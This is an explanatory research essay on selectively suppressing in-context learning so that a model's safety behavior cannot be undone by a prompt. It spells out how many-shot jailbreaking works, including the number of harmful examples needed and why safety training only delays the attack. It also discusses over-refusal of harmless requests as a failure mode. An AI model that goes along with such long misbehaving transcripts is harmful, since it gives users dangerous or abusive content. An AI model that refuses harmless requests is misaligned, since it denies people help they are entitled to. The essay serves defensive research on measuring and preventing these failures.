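# Can in-context learning be suppressed for some behaviors without losing it in general?

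## What selective suppression means and why it is wanted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to predict how a given text continues. They store what they learn in their weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. A model can still change its behavior in response to examples or instructions in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. This is called in-context learning, and much of the usefulness of language models depends on it. But it also allows a prompt full of bad examples to weaken the effect of a model's safety training. Selective suppression is the attempt to make a few chosen behaviors insensitive to the prompt while the model continues to adapt to it in everything else.

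### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt pairs the English word "bread" with the French "pain" on one line and "sea" with "mer" on the next, then ends with "cheese" and a blank. A capable model fills the blank with "fromage", although nobody told it to translate. Each completed pair is called a shot. The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Zero-shot means an instruction and no examples, one-shot means one example, and few-shot meant as many as would fit, which was then usually 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Later models accept far longer prompts, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found significant further gains from hundreds or thousands of examples.

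The term "in-context learning" may overstate what the model does. The GPT-3 researchers deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it saw in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, discusses this point.

The same structure can carry different content, such as pairs in which a person asks something harmless, like how long to boil an egg, and an assistant replies with an insult. After enough of these pairs, the most likely reply to a new question is another insult. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, tested this on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic had released in 2023, and also ran tests with violent and deceitful content. Five examples had no effect, but with 256 the model misbehaved consistently.

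### Safety training and jailbreaks

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, such as a polite refusal, and training raises the probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and training pushes the language model toward high scores while penalizing it for straying too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, give the ideal result of the second part as a formula:

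π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y on prompt x, r is the score, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. As long as β is finite, training can make an answer that the starting model could give rare, but not impossible. Training also acts directly only on the prompts that developers include, which typically don't contain dialogues with hundreds of bad examples. This fits with *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which observes that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a capability that the model may still have.

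A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) lists disguised wording, role-play and splitting a request over several turns among the common methods. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant readily misbehaves, and puts the real request at the end. The method became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says that a shorter window would prevent the attack entirely, but the company wanted a remedy that would let users keep their long inputs.

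### Where the question came from

Anil and colleagues also gave models examples from harmless tests, including trivia questions and logic puzzles. The models improved with more examples along a power law, the same kind of curve that described the jailbreak. Anil and colleagues wrote that if many-shot jailbreaking and in-context learning in general use the same circuits (parts of the network), then protecting against the jailbreak without compromising in-context learning "may prove challenging". Larger models needed fewer bad examples, so the problem seemed likely to grow.

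That warning is conditional, and curves of the same shape are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In a simplified mathematical model, Anil and colleagues found two distinct mechanisms that both produce power laws. Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still described the specific mechanism behind the attack as unexplained.

Anwar and colleagues' research agenda of more than 200 open questions includes one on how the stages of training affect in-context learning, and how developers could use that knowledge to "modulate" it. They pointed to earlier experiments as one lead. These had found that instruction tuning, i.e. fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, strengthens what the model expects before it sees any examples, so that examples override those expectations less easily. As a second lead, they cited other researchers' argument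 that in-context learning can fade if training goes on long enough, as the model comes to rely on what it has stored in its weights instead. Their question was about controlling in-context learning as a whole. Selective suppression is considerably more demanding because it must act on chosen behaviors and leave the rest alone.

### The goal in two conditions

A protected behavior is one that the context should not change, such as refusing certain kinds of dangerous requests. Selective suppression succeeds if two conditions hold.

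1. For a protected behavior b and any request q that calls for it, P(b | c, q) ≈ P(b | q) for every context c up to a stated length L. In words, the behavior stays about as probable as it was with no examples at all.
2. For every other task, the gain from examples (the score with n examples minus the score with none) is the same as it was before the intervention, for each n.

The word "every" makes the first condition demanding, but it is necessary because an attacker chooses the context, and a good average over typical prompts does not protect against the one prompt that works. The condition applies only up to the stated length. Anil and colleagues accept that merely delaying the attack might be enough for a model with a limited window, though they add that combining it with other jailbreaks shortens the prompt it needs. The first condition also does not require a good starting value, so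 a model passes if it helps with dangerous requests when it has seen no examples and goes on helping at the same rate. Ordinary safety training has to set the level, and suppression then has to hold it there.

The second condition is about how much the prompt improves the model's answers, because a model that answers well unaided would still score well on most tests even if it had stopped learning from its prompt.

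Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar pair of goals in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They treat a model's performance with no context as the safe baseline and, in experiments on nine tasks, try to limit how far a harmful context can push performance below it while keeping the benefits of helpful context. However, they focus on task performance, and their statistical guarantee covers only contexts that resemble the ones used to calibrate the method. An attacker's prompt may not resemble them.

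Which behaviors to protect is a policy question, and developers have begun to list them. OpenAI's explanation of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, separates a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override from a larger set of adjustable defaults. Helping someone make a bomb is against a hard rule, but the policy against abuse is only a default, so a user who asks to be roasted should generally get the roast. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also has "hard constraints", which cover a few high-stakes behaviors the model should never engage in. Under OpenAI's scheme, insults would not belong on the protected list, at least when the user asks for them, but they are convenient for experiments because they are easy to recognize and do little damage.

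### Aims that look similar

Deleting a capability is a more drastic aim than selectively suppressing it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an attempt to delete one by pruning, which means removing selected weights from the network. A proper test of deletion bypasses the model's refusals and checks whether it can still produce harmful content. The researchers therefore scored answers on specificity and relevance as well as willingness, so an answer that complied without usable content scored low. Selective suppression leaves the knowledge in the model but prevents the context from bringing out the protected behavior. This is valuable when the knowledge has good uses, since a model must know what an insult is to moderate a forum. Selective suppression does not protect against someone who can retrain the weights.

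Making a model refuse more often is not enough either. Anil and colleagues found that safety training, even on instances of the attack itself, made harmful answers less likely at first, but further examples in the prompt still raised their probability at much the same rate, so the attack worked with a longer prompt. Training a model to refuse even more leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, for example, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, a public prosecutor's policy that allowed discussion of bias in the selection of victims, together with five worked examples. This context should have changed the model's answer, but when asked why the targets in a case might all be male college students of color, the model still refused because the information could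 be used to discriminate.

Weakening in-context learning across the board would satisfy the first condition but lose the gains that Agarwal and colleagues measured. Such broad weakening can also happen by accident. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday dilemmas in which each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and always rewarded the same side. As intended, the models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. But they also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to, including on topics absent from the training data.

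Stubbornness explained only a small part of this inflexibility. Mostly, the models had lost the ability to tell which answer matched the view the prompt described. When Dierking and colleagues trained them further on that recognition task alone, the models regained much of their flexibility and mostly kept the new default. The experiment isolates a single one-sided signal, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that it represents deployed models. It is encouraging that the models could have both a firm default and the ability to follow context, but less encouraging that plain training pressure damaged that ability while building the default.

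### When context ought to change safety behavior

The two conditions assume that somebody can say where protected behavior ends and other tasks begin. Some legitimate uses sit right on that line.

One is a content policy. Companies that build products on a developer's model, which Anthropic calls operators, often need their own rules. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues wrote a policy for a game studio that permits slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another of their policies, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, is stricter than a model's usual standard and prohibits alcoholic drinks. In their scheme, only authorized people, never end users, may supply a policy, and the model's provider reviews it. A legitimate instruction in one part of the prompt could therefore be an attempted jailbreak in another.

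Examples conveyed these policies poorly. Zhang and colleagues scored models by multiplying the helpfulness of each answer by +1 if it respected the policy and by −1 if it did not. Aligning OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through the prompt alone, with five worked examples, lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.222. For other models, the benefit of examples was modest and faded at around 15 examples. Training a model to follow written policies worked much better. Operators might therefore lose fairly little if a defense blocked the influence of examples on protected behaviors but left authorized written instructions alone.

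Content moderation leaves less room to suppress in-context learning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model that sorts content according to a policy its user writes into the prompt, so a moderation team can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including four to six short, labeled examples of borderline content, some that violate the policy and some that do not.

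Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, relied on examples much more heavily. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prompt with 128 labeled online comments, half of them toxic, and asked it to label new ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.971, where 1 means catching every toxic comment with no false alarms. BERT, an older language model they fine-tuned on 4,000 such comments, reached 0.969. A defense that reacted only to the amount of abuse in a prompt would ruin this classifier. In principle, a better defense could tell the cases apart, because here the abuse is in the inputs and the answers are only labels, whereas in a many-shot jailbreak the assistant's own replies are harmful.

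But the same researchers also let users unblock a category of filtered content, in some cases with a single example or definition. An example in the prompt then makes a safety judgment more lenient, as intended. Whether this is personalization or an attack depends on who supplied the example and whose feed the filter serves, and the example's text may not reveal either.

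## How to measure whether suppression is selective

To test whether suppression is selective, researchers draw learning curves, which show how likely a model is to continue a pattern as the number of examples in the prompt grows. If suppression were selective, the curve would be flat for the behavior being suppressed and unchanged for everything else. A single score cannot show this because it doesn't measure how the model's response changes as examples are added.

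### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the pull of bad examples with negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a particular answer. An NLL of 0 means certainty, 0.7 means a probability of about 50%, and 4.6 means about 1%. They took a question with a harmful answer written in advance, put n other harmful exchanges in front of it, and computed the NLL of the prepared answer. The average over many questions followed a power law:

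NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the curve's starting height, and α sets how fast the curve falls with more shots. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is 0, the law gives a straight line on a log-log plot, with steepness α and height C at one shot. If K is positive, the line levels off.

The formula has no finite value at zero shots. Anil and colleagues also fitted a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which is finite there and falls slowly until n approaches the constant n_c. This variant fit one of their tests well even with few examples, although they concede that the better fit may be due to the extra parameter. Other researchers have since proposed a law that models in-context learning as Bayesian updating.

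The power law held for dangerous requests, insults and yes/no questions that probe traits such as psychopathy, as well as for the harmless trivia and logic tests. However, the curves for harmless tasks came from the model that Anthropic later fine-tuned into Claude 2.0, while most of the curves for harmful behaviors came from finished assistants. A test of selectivity needs both kinds of curve from the same model, before and after the intervention.

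Model size matters as well. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so each further example did more, and a defense that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. But this finding depends on the task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fitted a law with one term for the number of examples n and another for the number of parameters N:

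NLL(n, N) = C_n · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N · (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The law fit well on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On these tasks, a single slope α_n fit models of all sizes, and larger models differed only in having a lower floor. The law did not seem to fit the psychopathy questions.

### Three ways to move the curve

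A defense can raise C, flatten α or raise K. To compare the three, suppose that an attack works once the NLL has fallen to some threshold L. With K = 0, the number of shots this takes is

n* = (C / L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. The table below uses a threshold of L = 1, where the model gives the prepared answer a probability of about 37%.

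| Shots needed | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| C = 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

At 250 tokens per shot, 64 shots take 16,000 tokens and 256 shots take 64,000, which still fits easily in a long context window. At the shallower slope, the same doubling of C increases the length of the attack from about a million tokens to 16 million. If the slope is already shallow, raising C can be enough in practice, unless another jailbreak lowers C again.

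Flattening the slope has a larger effect. Halving α squares the number of shots needed to reach the threshold, which is why 64 becomes 4,096 in the first row. But the model still reaches the threshold at some finite length unless the slope is zero or the floor, K, is above the threshold. Anil and colleagues accordingly write that an effective solution should reduce the slope or raise K.

Over a short range of shots, a lower α and a higher K can look the same. When the floor K makes up half of the NLL, the line on the log-log plot is only half as steep as α alone would make it, so a straight-line fit there will give a flatter slope even if α has not changed. Differences in units can also confuse comparisons. Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, averaged it per token. If the answers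 are about equally long, this rescales C and K but does not change α, so readers can compare the slopes of the two studies' curves but not their heights.

An attack can succeed on some questions even when the floor is high, because the floor applies to an average of logarithms. Suppose that for nine out of ten dangerous questions the harmful answer stays at an NLL of 10, and for the tenth it falls to 0, so the model gives that answer with certainty. The average NLL is 9, which on its own suggests a probability of about 1 in 8,000, yet the attack succeeds on one question in ten. Researchers should therefore publish the spread across questions along with the mean.

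### Testing the protected behaviors

The first test is to measure each protected behavior at increasing numbers of shots, up to the full context length that users can reach. Tests with only a few shots can be badly misleading. When Anil and colleagues sampled Claude 2.0's answers to requests for violent or hateful content, none were harmful at 16 shots, but 4% were at 32 shots and 39% at 205.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuning defense on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context window. From the slope that remained on one dataset, they projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. The projection is rough, but the model accepts much longer prompts than that. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran it on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

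Kim and colleagues also found that longer contexts can make refusals less consistent, even when the added text is harmless. Each curve therefore needs a control that replaces the bad examples with neutral text of the same length. If refusals weaken equally in both cases, the model still fails the first condition of selective suppression, but the cause is something other than learning from examples. A defense against such learning may therefore not help.

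The second test is to sample answers and read them. Unlike sampling, NLL can detect a change in a behavior that is still too rare to appear in any sample, but it measures the likelihood of only one prepared wording. On the dangerous requests, the NLL of the prepared answers stayed in the hundreds at every length Anil and colleagues plotted, up to 64 shots. An NLL of 300 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^130. Yet at 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to between 14% and 37% of the questions, depending on the category, because a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways. A defense might therefore make the prepared answers less likely by changing the model's style, while paraphrases of them become more likely.

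The opposite error is also possible. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's NLL on harmful answers fell steadily as the number of shots increased, while the share of its answers that were harmful stayed close to zero over most of the range of shot counts.

Yes/no questions avoid the problem, since a one-word answer leaves no room for paraphrase. For refusals, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Refusals tend to start with stock phrases, so the researchers list many of them and add up their probabilities:

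P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every phrase y on the list

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases catches far more refusals than searching for a single fixed string, but it misses any refusal that begins with a phrase not on the list. It also cannot show whether an answer without those phrases is harmful.

The measured failure rate depends on how answers are sampled and judged. Ackerman and Panickssery used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so a harmful answer with a probability of 20% may never appear in a greedy test but still reach one user in five. To judge answers, Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 to recognize refusals, and it was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 hand-labeled examples. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of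 50%, but not to certify a rate below 1%, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of refusals would produce false failures even if the model refused every harmful request.

Judges can also disagree with each other. Ackerman and Panickssery used two models to judge whether each answer was appropriate, and their ratings were close on most datasets. But on one set of answers to prompts full of insults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 27% appropriate and GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% appropriate. When few answers are flagged, people can read every answer that either judge flags, plus a sample of the rest.

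### Testing whether useful learning survives

A flat curve on harmless tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost in-context learning. After Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless answers, further harmless examples in the prompt no longer made such answers more likely. Their explanation is that the model had already learned what those answers look like, so the examples added nothing new.

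The height of the curve helps separate the two explanations. Suppose that 64 examples used to lower the NLL on some task from 3 to 1. If the curve after training is flat at 1, the model now does without examples what it used to need 64 for. If it is flat at 3, the model has stopped learning the task from its prompt. Even a flat curve at 1 does not show whether the model can still learn something new from its prompt, so the third test uses harmless tasks that the model cannot do without examples.

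Ackerman and Panickssery built a simple test of in-context learning. Each example shows a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by a string of 16 "evens" and "odds", with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. This is good evidence that the ability survived, although the researchers had included some number-sequence tasks in the training data to preserve it. Tasks unlike anything in the training data would make a harder test.

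Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) provide many such tasks in *MIR-Bench*. They collected functions from introductory programming exercises, had GPT-4o write code to generate inputs, and ran the functions to get the outputs. A model sees between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs and must give the exact output for a new input. From 693 functions, they selected the 300 for which they expected many examples to help most. This subset, MIR-Core, is best for testing suppression, because a task that a model masters after four examples cannot show whether suppression has damaged its ability to learn from 200.

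Researchers also need the original model's curve for comparison. Most of the 15 models that Yan and colleagues tested stopped improving at 256 shots or earlier, even when more examples would have fit in the prompt, so a flat stretch beyond that point is normal. They attribute this to distraction, as the less informative examples draw attention away from the useful ones.

It would also be useful here to use one of their controls, in which they repeated the same 16 examples until the prompt was as long as one with hundreds of different examples. Most of the models they compared did better with different examples, which shows that those models were combining information from the examples and not merely responding to the prompt's length. If that advantage shrinks after a defense, the defense has probably damaged in-context learning.

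The choice of task affects whether a test can detect a loss of in-context learning. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models with up to 128,000 tokens of examples in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. With more examples, classification improved steadily and summarization improved gradually, but translation gained little. A translation test could therefore show no loss even if a defense had stopped the model from learning.

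Zou and colleagues also asked whether a model uses all its examples or just looks up the few that resemble the new question. They scored the model without the 10% of examples least similar to the question, then without the 10% most similar, and divided the first score by the second. A ratio well above 1 means the model relies on close matches. Classification tasks mostly had high ratios, while math and summarization had ratios close to 1. A defense might leave this kind of lookup intact while weakening the ability to draw a general lesson from many examples, and a test with only classification tasks would miss the damage. Zou and colleagues' benchmark, ManyICLBench, includes both kinds of task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) similarly extends many-shot testing from classification to math problems and reasoning about long detective stories.

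People also teach models through manuals, rules and data, and a defense could damage this as well. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models are unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of an invented programming language. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so nearly all of a model's score must come from the context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the benchmark's grading criteria and found that 72% rested on explicit statements in the context or task and only 2% on implicit examples. CL-bench therefore tests little learning from examples, so it can complement a test like MIR-Bench but not replace it.

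CL-bench may also be too hard for the small open models that researchers often use to test defenses. When it appeared in February 2026, the best of ten leading models solved 23.7% of the tasks, and if a model scores near zero before a defense is applied, its score can't fall enough to show damage. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with images and documents, separates three levels of difficulty: finding evidence in the context, applying new information, and learning new knowledge. A defended model that fails only at the third level can still find and apply information in its prompt but has trouble learning new knowledge from it.

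An overall check that takes little compute can run alongside these benchmarks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scores a model by its average loss (negative log-likelihood) on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context. More recently, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also tracks loss as context accumulates, then tests models on tasks with hidden rules. The score can reveal broad damage, but because it is an average, it could easily hide the disappearance of one particular kind of learning.

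### Tasks close to the boundary

The fourth test covers harmless tasks that resemble the protected behavior, since a crude defense is most likely to damage these. Learning to label toxic comments from examples, as in the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Mi, is a natural choice, but most models already have an idea of what toxicity is and could score well without learning from the examples. A better version would use a rule that the model cannot guess, such as a forum policy that allows swearing but bans mocking beginners. Researchers can then reverse the rule in the examples and check whether the model's labels change to match.

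A second prompt can present the same comments as the assistant's own replies. If a defense stops the model from imitating them but also makes the labeling worse, the defense is probably reacting to abusive words wherever they occur.

Ordinary long conversations also belong in the test, and the scoring method affects the result. When Ackerman and Panickssery had judges rate answers one at a time, the judges found the original and the fine-tuned model equally appropriate in everyday conversations. When the judges saw the two answers side by side, they preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. The fine-tuning had changed the style of the answers, which a yes/no rating was too coarse to detect.

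### Over-refusal and long documents

The fifth test checks for over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used collections from 2024, contain many harmless requests like this one. Researchers usually measure the share of these requests that a model refuses.

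*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) detects refusals by searching for typical phrases such as "I cannot", though the researchers acknowledge that their list is incomplete. The paper points out that safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 can't identify needless refusals, because these contain nothing unsafe and the classifier correctly passes them. Counting phrases also misses answers that appear to comply but leave out the important part. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore includes a five-step scale, from a full answer, through hedged or partial help, to a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation.

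A model that never refuses would do perfectly on harmless requests, so the test needs harmful ones as well. Ackerman and Panickssery drew 200 of each from OR-Bench. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports both kinds of error and combines them into a trade-off score. The combined score is convenient for ranking methods, but a claim of selectivity needs the separate figures, since a drop in one kind of error can hide a rise in the other.

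These collections consist of single requests, but a defense against many-shot jailbreaking may only take effect when the prompt is long. Researchers should therefore also put the harmless requests at the end of long, benign conversations. Otherwise they could miss a model that refuses such requests more often when the prompt contains many examples.

The last test uses long-document benchmarks to check whether a defense has made the model worse at using distant parts of its prompt. RULER generates artificial tasks of adjustable length, and InfiniteBench has inputs that average about 200,000 tokens. The models in *From 128K to 4M* (2025) found a hidden passkey every time in texts of up to 4 million tokens, but a model can locate a number without learning anything from the text around it. The test therefore also needs questions that require several pieces of evidence, such as those in LV-Eval,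 whose texts are up to 256,000 tokens long.

### How many trials are enough

A defense that works well will often produce no failures in a test, even if its true failure rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/N. A defense with no failures in 100 trials could therefore have a true failure rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

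Ackerman and Panickssery ran 100 trials for each combination of dataset and model. In several cases both models gave appropriate answers every time, so their table shows a difference of 0 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0. The interval has no width because the standard formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and there was none. Either model could still have had a failure rate of up to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and even at a failure rate of 1% the chance would be 63%.

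The calculation assumes that trials are independent. You learn little about how a model will respond to a new prompt from a thousand answers to the same ten prompts, so the number of different questions and sets of examples matters more than the number of samples. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive, but an attacker's prompts may be different. Researchers therefore also need to let people who know the defense try to break it.

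Showing that nothing useful has been lost also requires large samples. Ackerman and Panickssery found no significant difference between the original and fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which rates conversations on a ten-point scale. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 0.33 points to a loss of 0.57, so a noticeable loss remained possible. Over-refusal rates are also hard to compare without large samples. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports rates of 1.33% for a Mistral-7B model and 1.86% for the safety-trained system it proposes, on 913 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Chance could easily produce that difference, which amounts to 12 refusals versus 17.

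Before the test, researchers should state how large a loss of general in-context learning they would accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. MIR-Core has ten test cases for each of its 300 functions. If all 3,000 cases were independent, the difference in accuracy between two models that each get about half of them right would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Comparing the models case by case can narrow that margin, but a model tends to get cases that share a function right or wrong together, which widens it.

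## Arguments that the two cannot be separated

Anil and colleagues suspected that protecting a model against many-shot jailbreaking might damage its in-context learning. Other researchers have made the stronger claim that a model able to learn from its prompt can always learn bad behavior from it too. Several of their arguments rest on mathematical proofs, which experiments cannot refute. But the proofs depend on assumptions such as unlimited prompt length or hand-chosen weights, so they do not rule out selective suppression as fully as their conclusions suggest.

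### Examples as evidence

If a document begins with ten rude replies, the eleventh will probably be rude too, and a model that predicts text well should expect this. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a model knows a number of patterns a text might follow and gives each one a prior, which is its probability before any examples. After each example the model updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Its prediction is the average of what the patterns predict, weighted by their updated probabilities. With only two patterns, a bad one (b) and a good one (g), the probability of another bad example after n of them is

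p(n) = [ρ_b · P_b^(Kn+1) + ρ_g · P_g^(Kn+1)] / [ρ_b · P_b^(Kn) + ρ_g · P_g^(Kn)]

Here ρ_b and ρ_g are the priors, and P_b and P_g are the probabilities of a typical bad example under each pattern. K is the efficiency of learning. It multiplies the number of examples, because a long or informative example may count for more than one update and an uninformative one for less.

The effect of each quantity is easier to see in the odds that the text follows the bad pattern:

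odds after n examples = (ρ_b / ρ_g) · (P_b / P_g)^(Kn)

Suppose that K is 1 and that each bad example is four times as likely under the bad pattern as under the good one. If the bad pattern has a prior of 1 in 100, it becomes the more likely of the two after 4 examples. Safety training that cuts the prior to 1 in a million raises this to only 10 examples, because each example multiplies the odds by four. Reducing the likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.1 has a much larger effect, raising the number to 49 examples for the prior of 1 in 100 and 145 for the prior of 1 in a million. Roughly, the prior sets the intercept of the learning curve, and the ratio and K set its slope.

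This is a reason to doubt that suppression can be selective. Training can lower the prior of a single pattern, but that only delays the attack. Lowering K would slow the attack, but the formula has one K for all patterns, so the model would also learn French vocabulary from its prompt more slowly.

### What training changed

To find out which of these quantities training affects, Arora and colleagues first trained small models, with up to 16 layers, on text whose patterns they knew exactly because they had generated it from five artificial sources. They used the sources equally often, and the fitted formula correctly gave them roughly equal priors. The formula was also the best of four at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

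The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from just one of the sources, as a simple stand-in for safety training. A small amount of fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior toward that source but left the models' knowledge of the other four intact, so examples in the prompt could still return the models to those sources. The shift happened abruptly, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach it. Heavier fine-tuning also eroded their knowledge of the other sources.

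Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed the models' knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did. But it also made the models worse at predicting the source the training was meant to favor, and all four formulas fitted the resulting curves less well. So training in these experiments could change more than the prior, but not precisely.

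The evidence from real models is weaker. On seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, while the average errors of the three alternatives ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. Since formulas with no Bayesian content fit just as well, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. The formula is convenient for describing the curves, but its assumptions may not describe what happens inside a model.

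Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training to act as an assistant, with the instruction-tuned version. According to the fitted formula, instruction tuning lowered the prior of harmful behavior, but with enough examples the probability of the harmful pattern still rose to its ceiling. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' results. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation for instruction tuning, compared with the original training, to change more than the prior.

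One detail of the comparison suggests that the two might be separable. The instruction-tuned model learned better from its prompt than the base model on most of the tests, but not on the harmful requests. Training therefore moved the two kinds of curve in different directions, though it did not stop the attack. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and nobody had tried to make the training selective.

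### A learner that discounts some evidence

Even an ideal Bayesian learner would not necessarily copy bad examples, because its conclusions depend on which patterns it considers. Suppose these include a third pattern, in which a transcript of an assistant misbehaving is followed by a polite refusal from the real assistant. Bad examples are as likely under this pattern as under the one where the misbehavior continues, so no number of them can change the relative odds of the two patterns. If the refusing pattern starts out 99 times as likely, the model will still refuse about 99% of the time after a thousand bad examples, and its ability to learn vocabulary from examples will be unaffected.

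In terms of the formula, such a learner has a K of zero for one kind of evidence and an ordinary K for everything else. This is reasonable, because a stranger's collection of rude dialogues is little evidence of how a polite person will answer the next question. But the model must recognize where the transcript ends and its own reply begins, which an attacker will try to obscure, and its training must give the refusing pattern a high prior for transcripts of every length and style. Anil and colleagues' training on examples of the attack should have encouraged a pattern like this, yet it mostly moved the intercept. The Bayesian argument helps explain why such training falls short, but it doesn't show that selective suppression is impossible.

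### A theorem about bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result using similar ideas. Their framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. A model's behavior after a given prompt is the expected score of its next sentence. The model's probabilities over whole texts are then written as a mixture of a bad and a good component:

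P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The bad component has some weight, so α is greater than 0.
2. The bad component stays bad. Its expected score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
3. The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of how much likelier each further sentence is under P₋ than under P₊ averages more than β, a positive number, however long the text already is.

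Under these assumptions, for any ε greater than 0 there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

n = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The proof constructs the prompt by drawing n sentences from the bad component. By the third assumption, the average logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) over such prompts is more than βn, so at least one prompt s reaches that value. Conditioning on s changes the weights of the two components, exactly as evidence changes the odds in Bayes' theorem, and the good component keeps a weight of at most

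w = (1/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s) ≤ (1/α) · e^(−βn)

With n as given above, the right-hand side equals ε/4. Even if the good component then scores a perfect +1, the model's expected score is at most γ + 2w, which is no more than γ + ε/2.

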